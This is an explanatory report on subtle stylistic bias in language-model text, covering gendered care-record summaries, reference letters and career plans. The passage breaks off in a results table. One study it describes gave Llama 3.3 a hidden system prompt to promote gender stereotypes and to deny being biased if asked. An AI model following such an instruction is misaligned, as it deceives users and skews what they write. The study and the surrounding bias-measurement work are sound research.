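# Subtle stylistic bias in AI-generated text: how it is found, why it is missed, and how it could add up

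## What stylistic bias in generated text is

Stylistic bias in AI-generated text is a systematic difference in how a large language model writes about people, groups or positions. Wording, emphasis, order, tone or omission carries the difference, and no single sentence is openly prejudiced. (A large language model, "model" for short, is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt.) Here are two invented descriptions of one employee:

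> Dana Reyes led the clinic's move to electronic records, cut waiting times by a third and trained four new nurses. She gets on well with her colleagues.

> Dana Reyes is a warm colleague who gets on well with the team. She helped the clinic move to electronic records, and waiting times fell by a third while she was there.

Both descriptions are true and polite, but a stranger looking for a new manager would probably call the Reyes in the first one. The second opens with her temperament instead of her work and replaces "led" with "helped". It includes the fall in waiting times but no longer credits her with it, and it omits the four nurses.

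One pair like this doesn't prove that its writer is biased. Any writer might produce either text on a given day, and a model's output usually varies from run to run even with the same prompt. The variation becomes bias when it depends consistently on who is being described, for example when a model given the same facts keeps writing the first kind of description for men and the second for women. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that someone who hates cats is not necessarily biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally.

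Overt bias is prejudice that a reader can see in a single statement, such as a slur or an explicit stereotype. A factual error can be found by checking the text against its source. Neither check catches stylistic bias, though the line between stylistic bias and error is not always clear. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) gave summarising models male and female versions of news articles, and one summary of a female version said that a Melissa Levin was her company's first female executive. The model had made that up, so it is a factual error, but one with a gendered cause.

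### The forms it takes

Two terms describe most stylistic bias. Inclusion bias means that a text includes different facts for different groups although the source material is the same, as with the missing nurses. Linguistic bias means that the same facts are worded differently for different groups. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) uses both terms for summaries of care records. In those summaries, a man with dementia was "unable to meet his needs at home", while an otherwise identical woman "requires assistance with daily living activities".

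Linguistic bias takes many forms. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques of slanted political writing, which include selecting what to mention as well as choosing how to word it. Several of the examples below are theirs.

- Word choice: one country has a "government" and another a "regime"; one politician "noted" something and her opponent "claimed" it.
- Agentic against communal language: "she built the team" against "she supported the team".
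- Hedging: "the policy lowered rents" against "the policy may arguably have lowered rents".
- Order: "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" against "While his speech included several controversial claims, it was received well".
- Emphasis: three paragraphs for one side's argument and a subordinate clause for the other's.
- Grammar that hides who acted: "mistakes were made" against "the CEO made mistakes", or "the destruction occurred" against "the army destroyed it".

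Agentic language stresses achievement and independence, while communal language stresses warmth and cooperation. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) explains that gender stereotypes associate agentic traits with men and communal traits with women. The pattern is hard to object to because neither kind of language is insulting, but agentic language counts for more in an application for a job that calls for leadership.

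Some of these forms are easy to count. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) scores a message's certainty as (C − H) / (C + H), where C is the number of words like "will" and "must" and H is the number of hedges like "might" and "could". A message with three certainty words and one hedge scores 0.5, and a message with only hedges scores −1. Islam combined this score with counts of high-agency verbs, low-agency verbs and commands, and applied these measures to climate messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote for particular audiences. Messages for men tended to be more assertive, while those for women tended to be warmer and more hedged. Counts like these can't distinguish the two sentences about the speech, because both contain exactly the same words.

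### Framing: selection and salience

Communication research had a theory of this well before language models generated much text. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) took a term that several disciplines were using loosely and reduced it to two operations, selection and salience. To frame a matter is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular reading of it. That reading may define the problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement or recommend a remedy, and one sentence can do several of these. Salience means making information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Placement, repetition and links to familiar symbols can all increase it.

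The facts a frame omits can matter as much as those it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When it was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent did. Both descriptions give the same outcome, but each leaves out either the deaths or the survivors.

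Two of his cautions apply directly to generated text. Journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, so a text that mentions both sides does not necessarily treat them equally. Finding a frame in a text also does not show that it affects readers, because salience depends in part on what they already believe.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, apply the idea to models. Argument salience is how much emphasis a text gives each argument it raises, through inclusion, space, position and commitment. One answer from xAI's Grok 4 illustrates commitment, the least obvious of these. It includes arguments from both sides, but it asserts one side's points and mentions the other's only to dismiss them.

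### The counterfactual pair

Since neither description of Dana Reyes is wrong, inspecting them one at a time will not settle much. The usual remedy is a counterfactual pair: two inputs identical except for one attribute, whose outputs a researcher then compares. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, give a clear example, which runs like this:

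1. Fix a situation. Ana has a work meeting, and the model is to write a story about her.
2. Make two versions of the prompt that differ in one attribute. In one Ana is blind; in the other she wears glasses.
3. Run both through the same model, and repeat with other situations and other characters.
4. Compare the two piles of stories. If something turns up far more often in one pile, the attribute is the likely cause, because the prompts differed in nothing else.

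Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote the stories in Spanish. Each phrase was scored by the logarithm of its frequency in the stories about characters with a disability divided by its frequency in the control stories, whose characters had none. A score of zero means the phrase was equally common in both, and a positive score means it was more common in the disability stories. "Anyone can overcome" scored 3.38 and "turned into an inspiration" scored 1.57, while "shared laughs" scored −0.97. Readers are unlikely to flag the word "inspiring" in a single story, but across the whole set it takes up space that could have gone to a word like "reliable".

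The formal version of the idea is counterfactual fairness, which Rickman adopts from earlier work on prediction systems. Simplified, for a person with characteristics X it requires

P(output | X, attribute = a) = P(output | X, attribute = a′)

for every possible output. That suits an insurance premium, a single number. Whole paragraphs are much harder to compare in this way, so in practice researchers compare features of the text, such as its sentiment, its topics or the frequency of particular words.

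To find features that take some reading to spot, many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels the text of other models. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark which arguments each answer asserted, dismissed or left out, and compared its labels with those of two people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge's agreement with the two people was 0.90 and 0.89, and their agreement with each other was 0.85. This suggests the judge can apply a labelling scheme about as well as a person. Broader verdicts, such as whether a whole answer is "slanted", are harder for it.

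This method is harder to apply to politics, because swapping socialism for capitalism changes the facts in a way that swapping "Mr" for "Mrs" in a care record does not. Phan and colleagues therefore pair topics that play matching roles, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and define covert political bias as unequal treatment of the two. Each answer may look defensible alone, but the bias shows when someone compares them. A sceptic can still reply that the two topics deserve different answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026) weakens this objection by describing legally equivalent actions and varying the countries involved, with fictional and uncontested countries for comparison. All seven open-weight models tested treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly than the fictional or uncontested ones.

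### Bias compared with what?

Calling a measured difference between two texts a bias adds a judgement about how the texts should have been written. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never made that judgement explicit. It asks researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why.

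Whether generated text counts as biased depends in practice on the chosen baseline, and a different baseline can reverse the result. Steen and Markert showed this with four toy summarisers and a large set of CNN and Daily Mail articles, in which male words clearly outnumber female ones. Their score is the distance between the share of female words in the summaries and a reference share, so 0 means no bias.

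| Toy summariser | Sentences it takes | Score against an even split | Score against the articles' own split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Lead | The first three | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | One from family articles, six from sport, three from the rest | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sexist | The most male ones in sport, the most female ones in family articles | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Measured against an even split, the summariser built to be sexist appears the least biased, because it concentrates women in the family stories and so raises their overall share to about half. Measured against the articles' own split, Random and Lead correctly show no bias, since neither can amplify anything. But Topic still scores worse than Sexist, although it ignores gender and only takes more from the sports pages, where women are scarce. Steen and Markert concluded that skewed source material would distort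 any such comparison and switched to gender-swapped articles. With those, they found almost no gender bias in which people the real summarisers mentioned.

The human average is another possible baseline. Hossain and colleagues had students write career plans for invented graduates and measured the agentic gap, which is the average share of agentic sentences in plans for men minus the share in plans for women. The gap was 0.117 for students without AI help and 0.032 for students working with a neutrally instructed model. A model with a gap of 0.08 would therefore fail a test of equal treatment but still do better than the unaided students.

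The facts of a case can sometimes justify differences between texts. Rickman excluded records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because texts may legitimately differ where gender is relevant. Desimone and Alonso Alemany likewise discount words such as "cane" and "sign language". Giving opposing views equal space can also distort a debate. Phan and colleagues count false balance, which presents a fringe view as equal to a consensus, as a form of bias.

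Equal treatment seems the right default when the attribute is irrelevant, but the facts should override it when the attribute is relevant. Comparing a model with the human average can show whether the model makes things worse than they already were, but not whether the model is fair.

### Two kinds of harm

Blodgett and colleagues use the now-standard distinction between representational and allocational harm. A system causes representational harm when it portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. It causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third dimension, quality of service, which covers systems that work less well for some people.

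Stylistic bias starts as a representational harm. It becomes allocational when someone acts on the text, such as a care manager with a budget or an employer with one vacancy. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that representational harm often precedes allocational harm but can also do damage on its own. Of the 146 papers in the 2020 survey, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

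### Where the bias gets in

Training text is an obvious source of stylistic bias. In the news articles that Steen and Markert examined, 62 percent of the gendered words in one collection and 74 percent in another were male. Sports words clustered in articles about men, while "husband" and "children" clustered in articles about women. A model trained to continue such text learns this clustering too.

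Developers then use preference tuning to adjust a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), relying on a 2022 result, reports only limited improvement on bias benchmarks from preference tuning. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) still found significant gendered differences in persuasive writing by large models with extensive safety training. Tuning may also add a slant. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 18 models that favoured Biden over Trump, and favoured him more strongly after tuning.

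The last place bias can enter is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer or deploying company places ahead of the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with 50 demographic groups. Every model's descriptions showed more bias when information about the group was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. A deliberate instruction can increase bias far more. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the same Llama 3.3 model wrote career plans with an agentic gap of 0.019 under a neutral system prompt and 0.343 under one that called for stereotyped careers.

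A model's bias can also pass into text that a person writes with its help, which is called bias transfer. If many people rely on the same few models, writing may become less varied across authors, an effect called homogenization. Since later models learn partly from what people publish, a feedback loop is also possible, in which model output changes human writing, which then changes what the next models learn.

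## Summaries of care records for men and women

Councils in England arrange social care for older people, and how much care a person gets depends on how much need the council's staff perceive. Staff get much of their information from written records. A record can span decades, which is more than anyone can read before a visit. Rickman notes that people have come to avoidable harm because workers missed important details in their records. By August 2025, over half of England's local authorities used language models to support social workers, according to *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works.

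The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5 in a pilot at Swindon Borough Council. In medicine, 98 percent of general practitioners have access to an AI transcription tool through one supplier, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Christian charity CARE.

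Rickman's study asks whether a model would summarise the same record differently if the person in it were of the other sex.

### How Rickman built the pairs

Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people in one London authority, written between 2010 and 2020. He took each record's "pen portrait", in which a social worker describes the person's needs at the time of an assessment. He kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and dropped duplicates and any in which gender mattered to the case.

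Meta's Llama 3 then copied each portrait with the spelling and punctuation corrected, and rewrote that copy with the gender swapped, so that a Mrs Smith who could not get about "in her one-bedroom flat" became a Mr Smith who could not get about in his. Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions differed in their number of sentences or in the word count of any sentence, not counting gendered words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The average age of the people described was 82.5.

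Four models summarised both versions of every portrait. Two were from 2024: Google's Gemma, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), and Llama 3 itself, with 8 billion. Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Each model wrote summaries at six length limits, from 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to no limit, producing 617 × 6 = 3,702 summaries about men and 3,702 about women.

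Rickman generated 29,616 summaries (617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths), which make 14,808 pairs. Only 3,702 of those pairs are Gemma's, and they all come from the same 617 records. The LSE release mistakenly gives the total as 29,616 pairs, and Winson's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* and Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* repeat the error.

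### What equal treatment would mean

The study's standard is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. In full, it requires that

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub> = y | A = a, X = x) for every y.

Ŷ is the output, A is the attribute (here gender) and X is everything else about the person. The arrow means setting the attribute to a given value and leaving everything else unchanged. Both sides of the equation refer to the same person. If that person is a woman, the right-hand side describes what the model would have written had she been a man. Comparing real women with real men who have similar needs would not show this, because social workers may already have described the two groups differently.

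Because the equation compares probabilities, a model breaks the rule only if some summaries are more likely for one gender than for the other. Two summaries of the same record can differ without breaking it. Rickman looked for signs of unequal probabilities in the summaries' sentiment, themes and individual words. A difference between genders in any of these is evidence of unequal treatment, but a model that shows none may still treat men and women differently in some way that these comparisons do not measure.

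### Three ways to compare the summaries

Sentiment analysis uses software to score how positive or negative a text is. Rickman first tested three candidate scorers on the 617 input pairs. The two versions in each pair differed only in gender, so a sound scorer should rate them the same. For a scorer based on a model called DistilBERT, Rickman reports effect sizes of 0.39 and 0.33 for the two directions of swapping, while neither of the other scorers exceeded 0.02. Without this check, he would have attributed the scorer's own bias to the summaries, and Llama 3 might well have looked as biased as Gemma.

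He kept the other two, Regard and SiEBERT, but their scores on the summaries were barely correlated (0.09). As summaries grew longer, Regard rated them more positive and SiEBERT rated them more negative. SiEBERT was trained on reviews and tweets, which are very different from care notes. These scores can show that two sets of summaries differ, but they are not a reliable way to tell how.

To compare themes, Rickman made lists of words about physical health, mental health and physical appearance, and another of subjective words such as "dirty" and "rude". The two versions of each record used these words equally often, so any imbalance in the summaries had to come from the summariser.

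Rickman tested four themes in each of four models, which makes sixteen tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no real difference, so Rickman used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In outline, it ranks the p-values from the smallest up, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. T5, for instance, used more subjective language for men, with a p-value of 0.035. That would be significant in a single test, but it is the fifth smallest of the sixteen p-values, so the correction raises it to 0.035 × 16 / 5 ≈ 0.11, which is above the threshold.

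The correction matters more for individual words, because Rickman tested thousands of them. He counted a word as different only if it passed two tests. One compared its total counts for men and women, with the same correction. The other was a regression that allowed for the record and the length limit:

log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁ · gender + β₂ · length limit + β₃ · record

Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, so e^β₁ is the ratio of a word's use in summaries about men to its use in summaries about women. For "unable" in Gemma's summaries, β₁ is 0.30 and e^0.30 ≈ 1.35, so the word appeared about 35 percent more often for men.

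### What the four models wrote

| Model | Sentiment, women minus men (Regard / SiEBERT) | Themes that differed | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (2019) | −0.004 / 0.009 | Subjective language, more for men | 21 |
| T5 (2019) | −0.005 / −0.010 | None | 2 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | −0.002 / −0.006, neither significant | None | 0 |
| Gemma (2024) | 0.007 / 0.042 | Physical health, mental health and appearance, all more for men | 34 |

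Gemma stands out on every measure. Its summaries were more positive about women than about men, which probably doesn't help women in a care record, since a cheerful account of a frail person makes her seem to need less help. The theme counts point the same way, though the gaps are modest. Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health words and about 8 percent more mental health words for men than for women.

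The differences in single words are larger.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| require | 1,845 | 1,498 |
| despite | 478 | 753 |
| text | 2,726 | 5,042 |

Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man ("Mr Smith has care needs"). In a fifty-token summary, describing the document leaves less room for the woman's condition. Gemma usually used "despite" to say that a woman was managing well in spite of her impairments, and "complex" to describe a man's medical history.

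Gemma seems to have written more directly about what men could and could not do, and more vaguely about women, rather than simply making men sound worse. "Able" also appeared more often for men (848 uses to 689), while "ability" and "needs" appeared more often for women. The article mistakenly lists "status" among the words used more for men, although its own table shows 134 uses for women and 64 for men.

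The word "disabled", which featured prominently in the press coverage, is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma used it 18 times for men and once for women, but each record went through the model six times, so those 18 uses could come from as few as three records.

The following extracts come from Gemma's summaries of matched records.

| Man | Woman |
|---|---|
| "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
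| "treated for delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "a fall and subsequent health complications" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "Mrs. Smith's current situation and her healthcare needs" |

Rickman chose these pairs to illustrate the pattern, and the evidence for it is in the counts. The pairs also show how much a reader can miss, since the woman's summary in the last pair leaves out her broken neck.

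When the older models, BART and T5, treated men and women unequally, they tended to include different facts, whereas Gemma also worded the same facts differently. BART ended one woman's summary by saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a sentence missing from the man's version. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that is not statistically significant. Rickman points out that a single such sentence could still affect how a care worker treats the woman.

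The direction of the bias also depended on the model. BART used "disabled" 18 times for women and never for men, the reverse of Gemma's pattern. It used "emotional" mostly for women (33 to 6) and "anxious" almost only for men (30 to 1). At least one later article, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, confuses these results. It states that Gemma softened women's records into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety", but Rickman does not report this about Gemma.

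### Why one reader would not notice

"Despite" shows one of the clearest gaps between women and men in the study, but any one reader would rarely see the word. Gemma used it 753 times in 3,702 summaries of women, or about once in every five summaries, and 478 times in 3,702 summaries of men, or about once in every eight.

A social worker who reads twenty summaries of women and twenty of men can expect about four uses of "despite" for the women and two or three for the men. With samples this small, chance would erase or reverse the gap about a third of the time, assuming the uses fall at random. She would need roughly 240 summaries of each sex before the expected gap reached twice its normal random variation. "Complex" is rarer still, appearing in about one summary in 22 for men and one in 35 for women.

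She would also have to count uses of the word "despite", which nobody thinks to do. Her forty summaries would describe forty different people, so if the women seemed to be coping better than the men, the obvious explanation would be that they really were coping better.

### Omission, not invention

If a man's summary names a chest infection and a woman's does not, the model either left hers out or made his up. To find out which, Rickman searched every summary and its source record for 54 medical terms. In about 1.6 million checks (54 terms × 29,616 summaries), he found 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, 11 for women and 7 for men.

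So invented illnesses cannot explain Gemma's pattern, and omission is the likely cause. However, the search covered only named conditions, so it would have missed an invented reassurance, such as a claim that a woman copes well when her record does not say so.

### From the summary to the care

Rickman warns that women could receive less care than men with the same needs. For that to happen, a council has to use a model that words summaries as Gemma does, and someone has to rely on the summary instead of the full record. The milder wording then has to lower that person's estimate of the woman's need, and the visit that follows has to leave that estimate uncorrected. Rickman measured only the wording, and did not test how readers responded to it or observe any decisions about care.

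The intermediate steps are still plausible. In the working paper, Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to people who do not yet know the case, such as a manager deciding which cases to allocate. In one pair of Gemma's summaries, the 78-year-old man had "a complex medical history" and the matching woman lived alone in a town house. A manager who read both might well send someone to the man first. Rickman accepts that an in-person assessment should correct some of this, but thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct everything. A direct test would be to give each care manager one of the two summaries and ask how urgently they would act.

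The study also did not compare Gemma's summaries with ones written by people, so it cannot show whether a council that adopted Gemma would become less fair. Social workers who summarised the same records might have shown as much bias, or more.

Llama 3's clean result also needs some caution, because Llama 3 prepared the inputs. Using a model for this is not unusual. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), a test of bias in medical question answering, used the larger Llama 3.1 405B to swap the genders in its questions. But Rickman discarded every pair in which Llama 3's two versions had different sentence or word counts. The remaining records were therefore ones that Llama 3 had already handled evenly, at least when rewriting them, and this may have made it look less biased when it summarised them. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma, which was given the same pairs.

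Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic case notes and again found significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. He also cites Shan and colleagues (2025), who found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma on other counterfactual tests, and mentions contrary findings for summaries of Wikipedia content.

Another gap is that Rickman used portraits of at most 500 words, partly because data protection rules kept the real records off more powerful cloud computers. He sees no compelling reason why longer inputs would change the gendered language. That seems too confident about omissions, because a summary of ten years of notes has to leave out far more than a summary of one page, so there is more room for the omissions to differ between men and women.

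### Newer models and the tools councils use

According to Technology Magazine, Google said that its teams would examine the findings, and that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out. That is a fair point, since Gemma 7B was a small model even in 2024 and current models may write differently. But Google gave no evidence in its reply that later versions do better. The magazine also points out that Google has never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes. That would be more reassuring if councils disclosed which models they use, which LSE says is unclear.

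There seems to be no published repeat of the test on a newer model or on a council's own tool. The nearest work from 2026 is about medical decisions. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits how models prioritise emergency patients. It changes a patient's gender and first name while keeping the complaint, vital signs and history the same. Other versions change only the gender or only the name, which helps to separate the two effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audits six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. In both papers the model makes the decision itself, and a model that treats men and women alike in its decisions could still describe them differently in summaries that people use to decide.

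Many of the tools councils use also do a slightly different job from the models in Rickman's study, because they start from a recorded conversation. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, names two, Magic Notes from the company Beam and the government's own Minute. CARE reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found 85 local authorities using such tools for social care.

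Councils have mostly tested these tools for things other than gender bias. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that the Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities and found that councils' evaluations concentrated on efficiency and not on the people receiving care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the Institute describing current approaches to evaluation and ethics as "limited and light-touch". Kingston Council's trial of Magic Notes, described in the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, did find misheard names and poor transcripts for people with low verbal skills, but a person can find such faults by checking one transcript against one conversation.

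Official advice relies on the same kind of check. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) tells care providers that a member of staff must review any AI-assisted care plan to make sure it is accurate. One of Gemma's summaries gave a woman "a medical history of type 2 diabetes, dementia, hypothyroidism", and the matching man's summary listed the same three conditions but called his medical history "complex". A reviewer checking the woman's summary against her record would find nothing to correct. To notice the missing word, someone has to change the record to a man's and summarise it again. Rickman published the code for doing so in November 2024, and a council could run the same test on its own records and tool.

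## Reference letters and career plans

A reference letter has to show what a person can do, so a letter that makes a woman sound merely pleasant may lose her a job. The risk is different in a care record, which has to show what a person can't do. There, a summary that makes a woman sound independent may lose her some care.

Research on reference letters written by people had found that writers made men sound more professional than women, praised them more highly and described them in more agentic language. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) built on this research in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, looking for the same patterns in letters by ChatGPT and by Alpaca, an early open model.

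Hiring research suggests that readers find agentic candidates more employable, and software that screens applicants may react to such language too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated how well candidates suited a job. Women averaged 6.72 out of 10 when the advert used agentic language and 7.53 when it used communal language. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

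### ChatGPT and Alpaca in 2023

Wan and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for 120 reference letters, giving it almost no information about the people described. One prompt requested a letter for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at UCLA, and another for Joseph, a male student of the same age. ChatGPT had no other facts about either student, so it made up the rest, calling Kelly a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph a "natural leader".

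That pair is more striking than the average. Across the 120 letters, the odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high for men as for women. The ratio was 1.07 for words about leadership and 1.00 for words about professionalism.

The larger test gave the models something to work from. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each, and asked for a letter based on each version. This produced 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. Automatic classifiers then measured the share of formal sentences in each letter (a stand-in for professionalism), the share of positive sentences (a stand-in for excellence) and the share of agentic sentences. Wan and colleagues compared men's and women's letters with a t statistic:

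t = (men's mean − women's mean) / √(s<sub>m</sub>²/n<sub>m</sub> + s<sub>f</sub>²/n<sub>f</sub>)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of letters.

| Model | Formality | Positivity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.48 | 5.93 | 10.47 |
| Alpaca | 3.04 | 1.47 | 8.42 |

All six values favour men, and Wan and colleagues count them all as significant. But they use a 10 percent threshold, and the two values below 1.5 would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Formality is also a weak measure of professionalism, since a letter can discuss someone's family life in formal sentences.

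Agency shows the clearest difference in both models. The t statistic grows with the number of letters, so even a small difference can produce a large t. If half of ChatGPT's letters were about men, a t of 10.47 corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. Someone who compared one man's letter with one woman's would often miss that difference or find the reverse.

Wan and colleagues also concluded that the models amplify bias when they invent details. They picked out the sentences that the biography did not support and compared them with the whole letters. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were less agentic than women's letters as a whole. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were more agentic, and the p-value was 1.00. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means the difference ran strongly the other way, so the invented sentences about men were less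 agentic too. On all three measures in both models, the invented sentences differed from the whole letters in the same direction for men and women, so these tests don't show that invention widened the gap between them.

### Scoring agency sentence by sentence

The agency result depends on software that can tell an agentic sentence from a communal one. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024), two of the same authors, built a better classifier in three steps:

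1. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one twice, once in an agentic style and once in a communal style. In their model example, the agentic version has someone "being in charge of people and projects" and the communal version has them "being a part of" teams.
2. Two people labelled every sentence, and the researchers removed the unclear ones. This left 3,724.
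3. They trained BERT, a small language model, on most of these sentences and tested it on 373 that it had not seen.

BERT labelled 91.69 percent of the test sentences correctly. The 2023 classifier got 66.49 percent right, so the earlier letters study relied on a rather inaccurate tool. If its errors were unrelated to gender, they would have made a real difference look smaller rather than created a false one, and the true gap may have been larger than the reported one.

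Matching words against a list of agentic and communal terms scored 46.65 percent. Labeling every sentence communal would have given the same score, since 174 of the 373 were communal. The word lists apparently did not help distinguish agentic from communal sentences in this set.

The agency score of a text is the number of agentic sentences divided by the total number of sentences. In the first description of Dana Reyes at the start of this report, the sentence about her achievements is agentic and the one about her colleagues is communal, so the score is 1/2 = 0.5. In the second description, she "is a warm colleague" and "helped the clinic move to electronic records". If both sentences count as communal, the score is 0/2 = 0, and the gap between the two descriptions is 0.5.

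The example also shows how crude the score is. If the first writer had given each of the three achievements its own sentence, the score would rise to 3/4 = 0.75 with the same facts. The score means little for a single text but is useful when averaged over many texts of the same kind.

### Letters by gender and race

Wan and Chang used the classifier on biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters written by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their 5,400 prompts stated each person's race and gender outright and gave no achievements. They subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. The two percentages add up to 100, so a 10-point difference in the result equals 0.05 on the agency score.

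| Text | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.12 | 8.49 | 10.87 | 8.51 |
| Professor reviews | 1.86 | 6.57 | 8.14 | 11.51 |
| Reference letters | 4.64 | 9.33 | 10.84 | 9.44 |

Each figure is the men's average minus the women's, in points. For letters, the models' gaps are about 0.05 on the agency score, or half a sentence in a ten-sentence letter.

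Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than people. The professor reviews support this, but the biographies don't, since two of the three models had a smaller gap than the human writers. The letters can't test the claim, because Wan and Chang found no public collection of human letters and used the model-written letters from 2023 as the comparison instead.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 human-written letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme. They replaced the names, changed male words to female ones and trained classifiers to guess each applicant's gender from the remaining text. The best classifier was right 68 percent of the time, but 69 percent of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have done as well. Alexander and colleagues put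 more weight on a score that counts both genders equally, and they report that prediction stayed better than chance. "Emotional" and "humanitarian" were among the words that pointed to a woman. But these were real applicants with different careers, so some of the differences between their letters may have been deserved.

The generated letters also differed by race, with the most agentic language for White people and the least for Black people. In professor reviews, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 used the least agentic language for Black women. The prompts contained no achievements, so these results show the models' default associations with each group rather than how the models would reword an account of a real career.

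Wan and Chang then added a sentence to each prompt telling the model to show no bias in agency across gender or race. They scored bias by the variance between groups, where 0 means equal treatment. In GPT-3.5's letters, the gender score fell from 43.56 to 3.15, but the race score rose from 8.02 to 51.36. The average score over all tasks fell from 56.81 to 34.02 for Llama 3, rose from 45.81 to 57.06 for Mistral and barely changed for GPT-3.5. Anyone who relies on such an instruction should measure its effect on every group they care about.

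### 123 students write career plans

In these studies the model wrote the whole text, but in practice people often write with a model's help and put their own names to the result. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a model's bias remains in text written this way.

The participants were 123 undergraduates, most of them in their final year. Each student read a short biography of an invented graduate and wrote a plan of at least 200 words covering the graduate's best career, strengths, preferred work style and likely challenges. Each of the four biographies contained two agentic and two communal experiences, and only the name and pronouns changed between the male and female versions. In one biography, the graduate helped flood-hit communities with friends, built a circuit prototype alone, counselled new students and started a photography business.

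The researchers randomly assigned students to write without AI or with one of two versions of Llama 3.3. They instructed the neutral version not to be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs. They instructed the biased version to treat men as naturally driven and women as naturally supportive, to suggest stereotyped jobs, and to deny being biased if asked. Students with AI help sent between 3 and 15 prompts and submitted the final text themselves. They worked in a laboratory, so they had no other AI tools.

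| Group | Agency, plans for men | Agency, plans for women | Gap (95% interval) | Stereotype congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (40 students) | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 (0.013 to 0.227) | 0.450 |
| Neutral model (41) | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 (−0.054 to 0.122) | 0.390 |
| Biased model (42) | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 (0.150 to 0.330) | 0.714 |

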